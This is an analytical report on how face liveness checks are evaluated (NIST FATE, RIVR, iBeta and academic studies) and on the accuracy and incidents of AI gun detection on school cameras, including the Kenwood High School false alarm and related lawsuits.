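A BPCER of 4.38% would produce about 131,000 false flags across the 3 million faces that London's police scanned in a year. The face matcher produced 10 false alerts in that time. If one face in 10,000 were fake, BPCER would have to fall to about 0.0095% for half the flags to be right. An operator could reach that rate with a stricter threshold, but more fakes would get through, and the challenge's results don't show how many.

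The challenge ranked teams by ACER, the average of APCER and BPCER, which is a poor measure for crowds. The runner-up had an APCER of 9.20% and a BPCER of 1.91%. Its ACER was worse than the winner's (5.56% against 4.73%), and it missed nearly twice as many fakes. But it would raise only 210 false flags for each fake caught, less than half as many as the winner, so a police force might well prefer it.

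These rates apply to single low-quality images. If errors were independent, requiring five out of ten pictures of a person to look fake would cut false flags to about 0.003% of real people. But checking several pictures can't remove errors that recur in all of them. If the software consistently misjudged one real person in 1,000, perhaps because of heavy make-up or a scarf, there would still be ten false flags for every fake.

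What the system does with a flagged face also matters. Yu and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which only faces that pass the liveness check go on to the matcher. This is sensible at a door, because a rejected person can try again. On a street, it would remove 4.38% of real faces before matching, including those of wanted people, and someone in a mask would walk past without an alert. A watchlist system would have to match every face and report suspected fakes separately.

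Checking liveness only after a match would avoid nearly all the false flags, because matches are rare. It would also filter out alerts caused by pictures of a wanted person, such as those on posters or in newspapers. But someone who covers their face with a photograph or mask of a stranger never matches the watchlist, so the system would never check them for liveness.

### From 1 to 100 metres

SuHiFiMask does not show how performance changes with distance, because people moved freely. In *Long-Range Video Presentation Attack Detection*, Igene, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) filmed 250 volunteers at 1, 10, 50, 75 and 100 metres with a Canon camera and a Samsung phone. They sorted the faces into three classes: "live" (an uncovered real face), "spoof" (a printed photograph or a mask) and "props" (a real person in a wig, glasses, a hat or a scarf). A check with only two classes must classify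 a person in a scarf as either an attacker or an ordinary face, which hides any confusion between props and the other two classes.

They trained four networks on short clips from every distance and both devices, then tested them on people who weren't in the training set. The best, EfficientNet, classified 98.48% of the test frames correctly and had an ACER of 2.01%. It recognised 99.84% of spoofs, 99.01% of people with props and 96.51% of uncovered faces. The weakest, MobileNetV3, had an ACER of 6.99%. The table gives overall accuracy by distance.

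| Distance | EfficientNet, Canon | EfficientNet, phone | MobileNetV3, phone | Pixels between the eyes, phone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 m | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.5% | 607 |
| 10 m | 99.0% | 98.7% | 95.4% | 61 |
| 50 m | 99.3% | 98.0% | 81.0% | 12 |
| 75 m | 100.0% | 93.9% | 64.9% | 8 |
| 100 m | 98.1% | 93.2% | 71.3% | 6 |

The Canon's results hardly change because it had a telephoto lens. The number of pixels between the eyes is

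$$n=\frac{w f}{d\,p}$$

where $w$ is the distance between the eyes, $f$ the focal length, $d$ the distance to the face and $p$ the width of a pixel on the sensor. With a 600 mm lens at 100 metres, this gives $(63\times600)/(100{,}000\times0.0032)$, or about 118. The calculation assumes the sensor's full resolution for still photographs, and 4K video would have only about half as many. Even so, the Canon saw faces at 100 metres with as much detail as police usually want for matching at ordinary range. The price is a very narrow view, less than 4 metres wide at that distance.

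Igene and colleagues conclude that the sensor matters more than the distance. They suggest that similar cameras would work reliably out to 100 metres, while phone-grade cameras should be used only within 50. The first claim is reasonable for faces as well lit and steady as those of the volunteers, who only moved their heads slightly. It is less well supported for people hurrying through a crowd, and none of the footage came from a surveillance camera.

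With the phone at 75 metres, a face was only about 19 pixels wide, too small to show skin texture, yet EfficientNet was still right 93.9% of the time. Igene and colleagues think networks rely on outlines at such distances, and they deliberately included the area around the face in their crops. A network could also have used something else that differed between sessions. Whatever it used might not work in another place.

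Most errors involved props. The most common was mistaking an uncovered face for one with props, which would be harmless if the operator ignored that label. The networks also mistook some people with props for spoofs, which Igene and colleagues consider the riskiest confusion. EfficientNet did this to at most 1% of people with props. If a fifth of a crowd wore hats, scarves or glasses, that would still mean up to 20 false flags per 10,000 people from this group alone. At 75 metres on the phone, MobileNetV3 correctly labelled only 55.5% of people with props, compared with 82.5% of spoofs.

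Igene and colleagues write that no network mistook a spoof on its own for a live face, although one of their example pictures shows MobileNetV3 labelling such a spoof as live. The dataset contains no screen replays. The test masks showed people absent from the training set, which makes this test stricter than the 2023 challenge, but the masks were of the same general kinds as those in training.

Igene and colleagues also tested the networks against less familiar attacks, using three sets of images from other sources. Accuracy was 89% to 94%, and EfficientNet's error rate rose from 1.5% to between 6% and 11%. The paper gives only overall accuracy for these sets, so the errors could be missed fakes, rejected real faces or confusion over props. It also doesn't break down the results by distance, and some of the images came from close-range collections.

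### A mask the software had not seen

*Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner test of an unfamiliar attack. Manasa and colleagues filmed 28 elastic masks, printed with photographs of faces, on people and on mannequins. Their dataset has 51,218 images of these attacks and 3,760 images of 100 real people. They ran five existing liveness checks on it without retraining them. Each check came in four versions, trained on different combinations of older public datasets.

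The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes accepted equals the share of real faces rejected. For masks worn over the face, the average ranged from 1.95% for the best check to 17.41% for the worst, so a new kind of mask doesn't necessarily defeat software that wasn't trained on it. The choice of training data could matter as much as the choice of method, since the worst check's results had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points across its four versions.

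Manasa and colleagues set the threshold to let through 5% of the masks. At that setting, the best check rejected 1.94% of real people and the worst rejected 32.62%. They could set the threshold this way because they had the masks. An operator who has never seen an attack has to set it using older fakes, and the share of new ones that gets through may be quite different from 5%.

All the videos were filmed indoors with a phone, and the real people filmed themselves for a second or two after taking off their glasses. A surveillance camera would rarely get such clear pictures. If one face in 10,000 were fake, even the best check, with an error rate of 1.94%, would wrongly flag about 200 real faces for each mask it caught.

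## How liveness checks are tested

Operators who buy a liveness check seldom have a collection of masks to test it with, so most have to rely on tests by governments, universities and commercial laboratories. These tests generally follow ISO/IEC 30107-3, the 2023 international standard.

### One attack type at a time

The tester chooses the attack types, such as printed photographs or silicone masks, and prepares several fakes of each type, usually of different people. The tester then presents them many times and counts how often the check accepts one as a real face. This gives a separate APCER for each attack type, which is reported with the BPCER for real people in the same test. APCER means little on its own, since a check that rejected everyone would score 0%.

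An invented test with 1,000 presentations shows why the types have to stay separate.

| Attack type | Presentations | Accepted as real | APCER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Printed photograph | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| Photograph on a screen | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| Video on a screen | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Paper mask | 70 | 0 | 0% |
| Silicone mask | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| All types pooled | 1,000 | 33 | 3.3% |

The silicone mask gets through every time, yet the pooled APCER is only 3.3%. The pooled figure also depends on how many presentations of each type the tester chose. With 200 of each, the same product would have a pooled APCER of 20.2%.

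Even separate rates are hard to generalise. A face matcher's error rates shouldn't change much with a new group of volunteers, but ISO/IEC point out that nobody can assemble a representative set of fakes, because attackers can keep inventing new ones. They estimate that known materials alone allow tens of thousands of types of fake fingerprint. An APCER above zero proves that a fake can work, but a more practised tester might succeed more often with the same one. Slight changes to the hardware or software can also make earlier measurements useless.

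The standard also doesn't cover the security of the system as a whole, according to ISO/IEC. A system whose liveness check gets a perfect test score can still accept forged documents, as ID.me's system did from the man in wigs.

### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

In early 2023, NIST invited developers worldwide to submit up to two liveness algorithms each, free of charge. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports the results for 82 algorithms from 45 developers. All were passive, meaning they judged an existing picture or video without asking the person to do anything, and none used special sensors. NIST ran them on its own computers, using about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 images of real faces that it kept from the developers.

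The test covered nine types of attack. Ngan and colleagues wanted to discourage developers from tuning their software to particular fakes, so they named only the three types that several developers could already detect. These were photographs on paper or a tablet, silicone masks covering the whole head, and ordinary protective face masks.

NIST scored impersonation and dodging (which it calls evasion) as separate tasks. Developers entered all 82 algorithms in the impersonation task but only 27 in the dodging task, which is the one that matters for a watchlist. NIST counted fakes meant for impersonation in both tasks, since someone who looks like another person also avoids looking like themselves.

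Each algorithm scored an image from −1 (certainly real) to 1 (certainly fake), so its error rates depended on the threshold for calling an image fake. Ngan and colleagues reported results at two thresholds for each algorithm. At the first, the algorithm rejected 1% of real faces, and they recorded how many attacks it missed. This threshold suits places such as airport gates, where nearly everyone is honest. At the second, which suits access to a bank account, the algorithm missed 1% of attacks, and they recorded how many real faces it rejected.

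The table gives APCER at the first point. The typical figures are medians over all 82 algorithms, and the combined figures come from adding the scores of four algorithms.

| Attack type | Impersonation, best | Impersonation, typical | Impersonation, combined | Dodging, best | Dodging, combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph or screen | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| The same, cropped | 0.5% | 41% | 0% | 6% | 15% |
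| Silicone mask | 0% | 82% | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| Protective face mask | – | – | – | 0% | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 90% | 0.4% | 13% | 6.2% |
| Undisclosed type 2 | – | – | – | 12% | 1% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 92% | 10% | 62% | 26% |
| Undisclosed type 5 | – | – | – | 0% | 4% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 89% | 0.6% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Undisclosed type 9 | – | – | – | 5.2% | 0.3% |

The best algorithm did far better than the typical one, though the medians somewhat exaggerate the gap. NIST treated any image that an algorithm failed to process as a suspected attack. An algorithm that failed on 3.5% of real faces could not reach a BPCER of 1%, so NIST recorded its APCER as 100%. Another algorithm also had an APCER of 100% for photographs at a BPCER of 1%, but it caught 99% of them at a threshold that rejected 1.5% of real faces. If the five algorithms most clearly affected were counted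 as perfect, the median APCER for photographs would be about 21% instead of 40%. The same correction for silicone masks would lower the median only from 82% to 72%.

The columns of best results overstate what any one product can do, because they combine the strengths of different products. For example, the algorithm that caught every silicone mask missed 72% of attacks of undisclosed type 7.

Some algorithms seem to have relied on clues around the face. One missed 1.6% of the photographs when the edge of the paper or tablet and the attacker's hands were visible. After NIST cropped these out, it missed 60%. A watchlist system that passes only a tight crop of the face to its liveness check would create the same problem.

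Dodging was harder to detect than impersonation, even when the images were the same. The algorithm that did badly on cropped photographs missed 1% of silicone masks in the impersonation task and 60% in the dodging task. Ngan and colleagues take such differences as evidence that developers designed the two functions to detect different attacks. The tenth best of the 27 algorithms for detecting dodging missed 51% of photographs and 68% of silicone masks.

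Video helped some algorithms and not others. In the impersonation task, one algorithm had to reject 19% of real faces in still pictures to catch 99% of attacks, but only 2% in videos of the same people. In the dodging task, another algorithm missed 68% of attacks in still pictures and 81% in videos. These comparisons used only 79 impersonation videos and 209 dodging videos.

### Combining four algorithms

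Ngan and colleagues combined algorithms in the simplest possible way, by adding their scores:

$$s=s_1+s_2+s_3+s_4$$

If four algorithms give a mask scores of −0.3, 0.9, 0.8 and −0.1, the total is 1.3, because the two that recognise the mask outweigh the two that narrowly miss it. Adding the scores works when the algorithms make different mistakes, and the gains were often large. For undisclosed type 1, the combination missed 0.4% of impersonation attacks, compared with 7% for the best single algorithm. In the dodging task, the combination did worse than the best single algorithm on cropped photographs and on undisclosed type 5.

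NIST chose the four from the best performers on these same images, so combining them would probably help less on new ones. It would also be slow. Going by NIST's timings, running the four dodging algorithms one after another on its server would take about 6.7 seconds per picture. A camera supplying two pictures a second, each with several faces, would need many such servers.

### After 2023

The developers have had more than three years to improve on these prototypes, and NIST doesn't appear to have repeated the test in the same form. The nearest successor is the Remote Identity Validation Rally, which NIST runs with the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Transportation Security Administration. It tests products that check a person's identity online from a selfie and an identity document.

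RIVR's first liveness results came out in March 2026 and covered 12 passive checks and 6 active ones, which ask the user to do something. The best APCER was 0%, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that one Identy.io product had that score but rejected 6% of real users, so it missed the required BPCER. Only Paravision met the more ambitious BPCER goal, with a rate below 0.5%.

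Perfect detection of the fakes chosen for the test is therefore possible in 2026, but it isn't the norm. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* describes wide differences between products. The public record probably makes the field look better than it is, because the rally identifies products by codes and companies with good results have the most reason to identify themselves. Singal (2026) reports in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* that DHS plans to name participants in the third rally.

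### Real people in poor light

NIST could set every threshold so that exactly 1% of its real faces failed, but a buyer can't, because a check set to reject 1% of people in one place may reject far more in another. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) measured how large this difference can be. They work at a laboratory of SAIC, an American government contractor, and at DHS, which paid for the study.

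In September 2024, 634 paid volunteers took selfies with an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. The researchers then ran nine commercial passive checks on the selfies. Each vendor had set its product to reject 1% of real people.

About half of the volunteers took pictures in an enclosure, where a staff member guided them and asked for another picture if the first was poor. They did this once in office lighting (600 to 650 lux) and once in near darkness (0 to 20 lux). All the volunteers also used an app that took the picture automatically, in bright light but without help from staff.

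| | Office light | Automatic capture | Low light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average BPCER | 4% | 8% | 14% |
| Median BPCER | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| Products below 3% on every phone | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The averages are much higher than the medians because a few products did very badly. On the iPhone, one product rejected nobody in office light but 66% of people in low light. On the Samsung, it rejected only 4% in low light. Another product rejected 44% of people on the Samsung even in office light.

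Howard and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of the conditions from differences between products and phones. It works with odds, the probability of an error divided by the probability of no error. Low light multiplied the odds by about four and automatic capture by about two. For a typical product with a BPCER of 1.4% in office light, the odds are $0.014/0.986=0.0142$. Low light raises them to about 0.058, which corresponds to a BPCER of

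$$\frac{0.058}{1+0.058}\approx5.4\%$$

The model's figure for automatic capture is 2.8%. The effect of automation is less certain, because the light in that part of the study was also warmer and came more from the front. Office light and low light can be compared more directly, because staff guided the capture in both.

The study included no fakes, so it doesn't show whether bad light also lets more attacks through. Bad light could do so indirectly, since Howard and colleagues warn that operators facing complaints from real users may loosen the threshold, which would weaken the check in good light too.

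### What a laboratory certificate covers

Vendors usually advertise a pass from an accredited laboratory instead of a result in a government test. One of the best-known laboratories is iBeta, an American company accredited by NIST's programme to test against the standard. According to iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022), the standard sets no pass mark, so no product can be "ISO certified". iBeta can only confirm that it tested the product as the standard requires, and it applies its own limits for a pass.

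The table shows the 2022 limits for iBeta's first two levels and for certification by the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords.

| Test | People | Attack types | Material cost per type | Attacks | Most successful attacks allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iBeta Level 1 | 10 | 6 | $30 | 900 | 0% |
| iBeta Level 2 | 10 | 5 | $300 | 750 | 1% |
| FIDO | 15 | 14 | – | 2,100 | 15% or 7%, depending on level |

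FIDO used more types of attack and also measured how well the product recognises real users, although it looks more lenient. It has since tightened its rules by requiring more people in some tests in version 5.0, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026).

A typical certificate is a one-page letter. *Iris ID PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (Borgstrom, 2025) covers one face recognition device running one version of its software. iBeta attacked it 150 times with each of five types of fake, spending at most 24 hours on each type, and showed it a real face after every three fakes. The device accepted none of the 750 fakes. The BPCER appears only in the final report, so a customer who sees only the letter can't tell how many real people the device turned away. iBeta's 2022 limits don't cover BPCER either, so a vendor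 could in principle pass with a threshold too strict for daily use.

The pass applies only to what iBeta tested. *Iris ID PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (Borgstrom, 2025) reports a perfect result for the same device against 900 simpler attacks five months earlier, but on an older version of the software. Vendors update their software often, and by the standard's reasoning, each update could change the result.

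The vendor pays for the test, which gives the laboratory some reason to keep its clients happy. But the laboratory could also lose its accreditation, and iBeta doesn't let clients choose the attacks. A bigger problem for buyers is that failures aren't made public. According to *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a sponsored post on Biometric Update, a vendor that fails in the main testing phase can try again once if it contracts for the extra hours. The two letters don't list earlier attempts, so a reader can't tell whether a vendor passed on its first or second try.

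Liveness checks now commonly get through testing without a single successful attack. Biometric Update's *Five vendors clear iBeta PAD Level 2 as biometric security benchmark rises* lists five more that did so in the summer of 2026. A Level 2 certificate still distinguishes these products from untested ones, but it no longer helps a buyer choose among them.

Vendors have therefore begun to seek Level 3, which iBeta introduced in 2025. It includes custom-made, very realistic masks, and testers have more time to adapt the attack and the surroundings to the product. A higher level doesn't necessarily mean a larger test. In one Level 3 test, BixeLab, another laboratory, used 100 attacks of four types, and eight people presented their real faces a total of 40 times, according to Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance*. With only 40 presentations,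 each wrongly rejected face raises BPCER by 2.5 percentage points. BixeLab has warned that people often quote such results without the test conditions, according to Biometric Update's *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking, BixeLab offers guidance on interpretation*.

University competitions offer a check on the certificates. In LivDet-Face, the organisers run each entry without an internet connection on images its developer has never seen, and fix the threshold in advance. The 2024 winner in the image category had an average error of 4.93%, according to Biometric Update's *Mitek’s passive liveness impresses in biometric image benchmark*. That average includes wrongly rejected real faces, so it doesn't contradict the perfect scores on the certificates. Mitek says its algorithms took the top three places in 2026, but it hasn't published their error rates.

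### From selfies to ceiling cameras

All these tests resemble face checks on a phone or at a door much more than surveillance from a ceiling camera. NIST's pictures each show one cooperative person, roughly centred and with a neutral expression. Howard and colleagues' volunteers held the phone themselves, and changing the phone still raised one product's BPCER in low light from 4% to 66%. A ceiling camera differs from any phone in its angle, distance and lens, so a low BPCER on a certificate is weak evidence of how a product will perform with one. The product may also detect fakes less well there, since networks trained on close-range pictures did little better than guessing on Fang and colleagues' surveillance footage.

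Tests of a complete system can also define a successful attack in a way that doesn't fit the attacker's goal. In FIDO's test, a fake succeeds only if it passes the liveness check and matches the enrolled person it imitates. Someone avoiding a watchlist wants to pass the liveness check and match nobody, so FIDO's test would count a mask of a stranger that achieved this as a failed attack.

Bad laboratory results probably carry over to surveillance cameras better than good ones. A check that misses silicone masks in sharp, centred pictures is unlikely to catch them in a distant view from above, so an operator can use laboratory results to rule products out. A tester could then test the remaining products by applying the standard's procedure to the installed camera, with volunteers walking past it wearing each type of fake and wearing none. The standard provides for tests of dodging and of systems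 that search a list of people, but none of the laboratory or government tests described here used a surveillance camera.

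## Gun detection on school cameras

School districts that buy visual gun detection have much less evidence of how well it works than buyers of liveness checks, who can look up some government test results. Gun detection vendors publish little about accuracy, and independent evaluations are rare. Most of what the public knows comes from the vendors and from incidents in which something went wrong.

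### From a suspected gun to an alert

The main American suppliers are Omnilert, ZeroEyes and VOLT AI, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*. Omnilert says more than 600 schools in 50 districts use its software. ZeroEyes operates in 43 states, according to Jacobs's *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*.

Both companies connect their software to a school's existing cameras. An object detector searches the frames for firearms, and the software sends any detection that scores above a threshold to a reviewer who works for the company. ZeroEyes told Undark that its reviewers don't watch live video and that their screens stay blank until the software finds a gun.

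ZeroEyes and Omnilert differ in who makes the final decision. ZeroEyes's own staff decide whether the object is a threat and then notify the police and the school. In Baltimore County, Maryland, Omnilert's reviewers pass the alert to the district's safety staff, who review it again and either cancel it or call the police.

The vendor can use a lower detection threshold than would otherwise be practical because reviewers can discard most of the extra false detections. But reviewers only see what the software sends them, so they can't catch a gun that the detector misses.

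### Why guns are harder to detect than people

A handgun is roughly 20 cm long, so if an adult appears 170 pixels tall, the gun is at most about 20 pixels long. Many detectors also shrink the picture before they process it. If the software reduces a frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 416, a common size in research, the gun is about 4 pixels long and the person about 37 pixels tall. Software can keep more detail by processing enlarged parts of the picture, but that takes more computing time.

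Guns are hard to detect in video because the hand hides part of the gun and guns vary in size and shape. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Videos*, also cite poor video and harmless objects held at unusual angles. They tried several networks designed to recognise actions such as walking or playing, and none was good at finding guns. They blame this partly on a shortage of labelled gun videos for training.

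Training images of guns are also scarce. COCO, which developers use to train many general detectors, covers 80 kinds of object, including people and knives but not firearms, so researchers assemble their own datasets. *ArmFormer* (2025) used 8,097 images from Google's Open Images and IMFDB, an online catalogue of guns in films. Dumitru and Spînu trained their own weapon detector because they found no public one that was robust enough for surveillance. They included pictures of phones, wallets and other hand-held objects, not marked as weapons, to teach the network to ignore them.

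Film stills and stock photographs tend to show guns much larger and more clearly than a ceiling camera does, so high scores on such collections are weak evidence of how well a detector will work in a school. *City Sentinel* (2026) cites earlier weapon detectors with a mean average precision (the mean across weapon types) of 85 to 93, all measured on purpose-built collections.

In *On the influence of artificially distorted images in firearm detection performance*, Corral-Sanz and colleagues (2024) trained YOLOv5 on about 4,100 pictures and tested it on 892 others. It found 92% of the long guns but only 74% of the handguns, a difference they attribute to the handguns' smaller size and greater variety. A version of the network with a third as many parameters did almost as well, so a larger model may not help much.

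The network also made 73 false detections in those 892 pictures. At two frames a second, the same rate would produce one false detection every six seconds on each camera. The rate in a school would differ, because every test picture contained a gun and most school footage doesn't, but the estimate shows why vendors don't send raw detections to the police.

Because guns are small, some researchers also look at the person. Rastogi (2025), in *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance*, combines body position with the weapon's appearance. This could help when a hand covers most of a gun. It could also make the system mistake a harmless object for a gun if someone holds it like one, which may have happened at a Maryland school in 2025.

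### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

That evening, 16-year-old Taki Allen and three friends were waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County for a ride home from football practice. Allen had a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's software flagged him as possibly holding a gun, and the company's reviewers agreed that the picture "closely resembled a gun being held", a spokesperson told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. Baltimore County Public Schools published this timeline of what followed.

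| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

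The police therefore arrived 17 minutes after the officials had cancelled the alert. Officers approached with guns drawn and detained all four teenagers. They found no weapon. They then looked at the picture from the alert, and several concluded that it looked more like a bag than a gun, according to WMAR-2 News. (CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* places the cancellation after the search, which contradicts the district's timeline.)

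Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated the alert and published its report in November 2025. According to The Banner, 15 people received the alert, 5 from the school system and 10 from the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. The inspector general found that anyone viewing the alert this way on a phone could overlook the separate text message cancelling it. The principal told the inspector general's office that they noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

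The district said that most recipients got these messages only for awareness and that the principal should have contacted the central safety office. The investigators couldn't confirm that staff had learned this procedure. School officials said administrators had in-person training before the system went live, but the investigators received no attendance records. They recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained administrators and police that November.

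Sending an alert to 15 people before the district has reviewed it saves time if the gun is real, but any one of them can set off a police response to an alert that the reviewers have already rejected. Waiting for the review at Kenwood would have prevented the incident. It would also have delayed the alert by about two minutes, and a real shooting can be over in less time than that. A district could keep the early warning and reduce the risk by having the police dispatcher check the alert's current status before sending officers.

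### A bag of chips or a hand

Omnilert and the inspector general explained the false alarm differently. The company's spokesperson blamed unusual lighting, the bag's colours and how Allen was holding it, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*. The inspector general wrote that the perceived threat came from the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand, and that the software had not detected a bag of chips as a threat. The report describes an unidentified item sticking out slightly beyond his fingers, near the hip or pocket.

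These explanations overlap, since the company also mentioned how Allen held the bag. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), a Newsweek article written with the help of an AI assistant, describes the inspector general's finding as a combination of hand movement, the object's position and its reflective surface. A detector scores an area of the picture that contains both the hand and the object, without giving a reason for the score. To separate the two causes, someone would have to run the same software on altered versions of the video, for example with the bag removed or the hand turned. The published accounts don't mention such a test.

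The inspector general also found that the software "did not show any bias", because it responds to objects and doesn't take race or gender into account. Allen is Black, and his grandfather disputes this finding. The grandfather told The Banner that he was sceptical of the technology's use on Black people, especially those with dark skin, and questioned whether the principal would have reported white students. Software that doesn't take race into account can still make more mistakes with one group than another, for instance if dark skin changes the contrast between a hand and what it holds. Checking for this would require comparing false alarm rates between groups, which the reported findings don't do. Testing the software would not answer his question about the principal, which concerns a human decision.

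### What the alert figures mean

The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras in the system, while the district had said "over 7,000". Omnilert had sent the district thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required notifying the police.

Omnilert's reviewers removed most of the software's false detections before they reached the district. According to Matthews, the inspector general found that the reviewers filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. So out of every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the district and fewer than 4 required a call to the police. The figures don't show whether the reviewers also discarded any real guns.

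A lawyer for the students told WMAR-2 News, in *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, that the county gets 12 false positives a day. Over two years, that would be about 8,800, which fits the inspector general's "thousands". That is only about one false alert per camera every two years, but about one every two weeks for each of the district's 165 schools. If a real gun ever appeared, staff would have to recognise it after dozens of false alerts.

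The students' lawsuit calls more than 99% of the alerts false positives, which goes further than the inspector general did. Matthews points out that some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, and a detector that flags a realistic replica is arguably working correctly. The true share of mistakes is therefore probably below 99%, but nobody has published it.

The lawsuit also alleges that the software gave the Kenwood detection a 90% probability of being a firearm. Such a score mainly reflects how closely part of a picture resembles the guns in the training pictures. Because real guns are so rare on school cameras, most detections can be wrong even when their scores are high. A principal or police officer who reads "90%" as the chance that a student is armed would badly overestimate the danger.

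### The students' lawsuit

The four students sued in Baltimore County Circuit Court on 17 November 2026, according to *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held liable* (Eberhart, 2026). The defendants include Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal and police officers. The students allege unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence. They want damages and an order that stops the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. No court has ruled on their claims.

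The complaint adds several allegations to the official timeline. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports its claim that the district had set up the system to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's reviewers approved an alert. The complaint says the principal opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation and sent the school's police officer a screenshot. Simpson (2026), *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, reports the complaint's account that eight officers in at least six cars then came to the school and handcuffed and searched all four students. The students also allege that the officers had the picture but didn't review it before drawing their guns.

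The students' lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation, but the district says the principal didn't know about it. The inspector general's account supports the district on this point but relies on what the principal told investigators. Either way, the alert system did not stop a cancelled alert from reaching the police as a live threat.

Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that the incident should not have happened and that it was "truly sorry" for the students' fear. It defended sending anything that could be a firearm to human reviewers, because it considers missing a real gun the worst possible outcome. It also said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Soon after the incident, the company had said that its system "operated as designed". That is a fair description of the detector and the two reviews, but it does not cover what happens after them, which a district has to manage.

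### A gun that the cameras missed

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, shot and killed a 16-year-old girl in the cafeteria, wounded another student and then killed himself. He fired 10 shots in 17 seconds. Omnilert's gun detection software was running at the school that day but raised no alarm.

Omnilert told Undark that the location had cameras, but the gun did not appear in view of any camera running gun detection. The company has since advised schools to run the software on every suitable camera. The school district also blamed the position of the cameras, according to Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting*.

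In May 2026, an injured student sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. According to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*, the complaint quotes a district spokesperson as saying that the shooter "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read". That suggests a different kind of failure. If no camera running the software had the gun in view, even a perfect detector would have missed it, and the remedy is better coverage. If the gun was in view but too far away, the detector or the camera's resolution was inadequate. Omnilert's explanation is more specific, but the company has a stake in which explanation is accepted.

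The lawsuit alleges that Omnilert knew that factors such as camera placement, distance and lighting limit detection, and didn't adequately disclose this. It also alleges that the company removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" from its website after the shooting. Nobody has proved these claims in court. The school had no metal detectors at the time of the shooting. Days later, the district installed entry scanners there from Evolv, which the Federal Trade Commission had barred in 2024 from making unsupported claims about its products.

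### A clarinet in Florida

At Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, ZeroEyes's software flagged a student's clarinet as a gun. Jacobs reports that the school went into a "code red" lockdown and that police responded. ZeroEyes staff confirm each detection before the company notifies a school, but this review didn't prevent the lockdown.

In a message, the principal asked parents to talk to their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon", which suggests that the student had posed with the clarinet. How someone held a harmless object may therefore have contributed to both this false alarm and the one at Kenwood.

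Both cases also show the limits of human review, which vendors use as a second opinion. A reviewer who sees the same picture as the software can make the same mistake. At Kenwood, Omnilert's reviewers approved a picture that three local officials rejected within two minutes. The officials may have known the setting better, or the reviewers may have followed the company's policy of forwarding anything doubtful. Reviewers would probably repeat fewer of the software's mistakes if they could also see another camera's view or ask someone at the school.

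### The companies' case

The main argument for visual gun detection is that it can warn people before anyone fires a shot. Acoustic sensors can't, because they detect the sound of gunfire. A ZeroEyes executive told KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, that earlier information gets the police there sooner. The time gained depends on when the gun appears on camera relative to the first shot, which varies between attacks.

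The software can also watch thousands of cameras at once. Das and colleagues note that people who monitor video get bored and make mistakes, particularly late at night. Schools already have the cameras, which keeps the cost down. Baltimore County has a three-year contract worth $2.6 million, and the inspector general put the monitoring service at $560,000 a year, or about $5 per student. Omnilert describes its product as one layer of a school's security and says it can also lock doors and send warnings automatically.

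ZeroEyes told KTNV that it had sent clients about 4,000 alerts so far in 2026, and that more than 160 of them, or about 4%, had led the police to apprehend someone, though not necessarily to make an arrest. This rate isn't comparable with Baltimore County's figure of less than 1%, because ZeroEyes serves many clients besides schools and an apprehension is a different outcome from a call to the police. The remaining alerts could include toy guns and legally carried guns as well as mistakes. The company has separately said that it had identified more than 1,000 guns, but that total combines real and fake ones.

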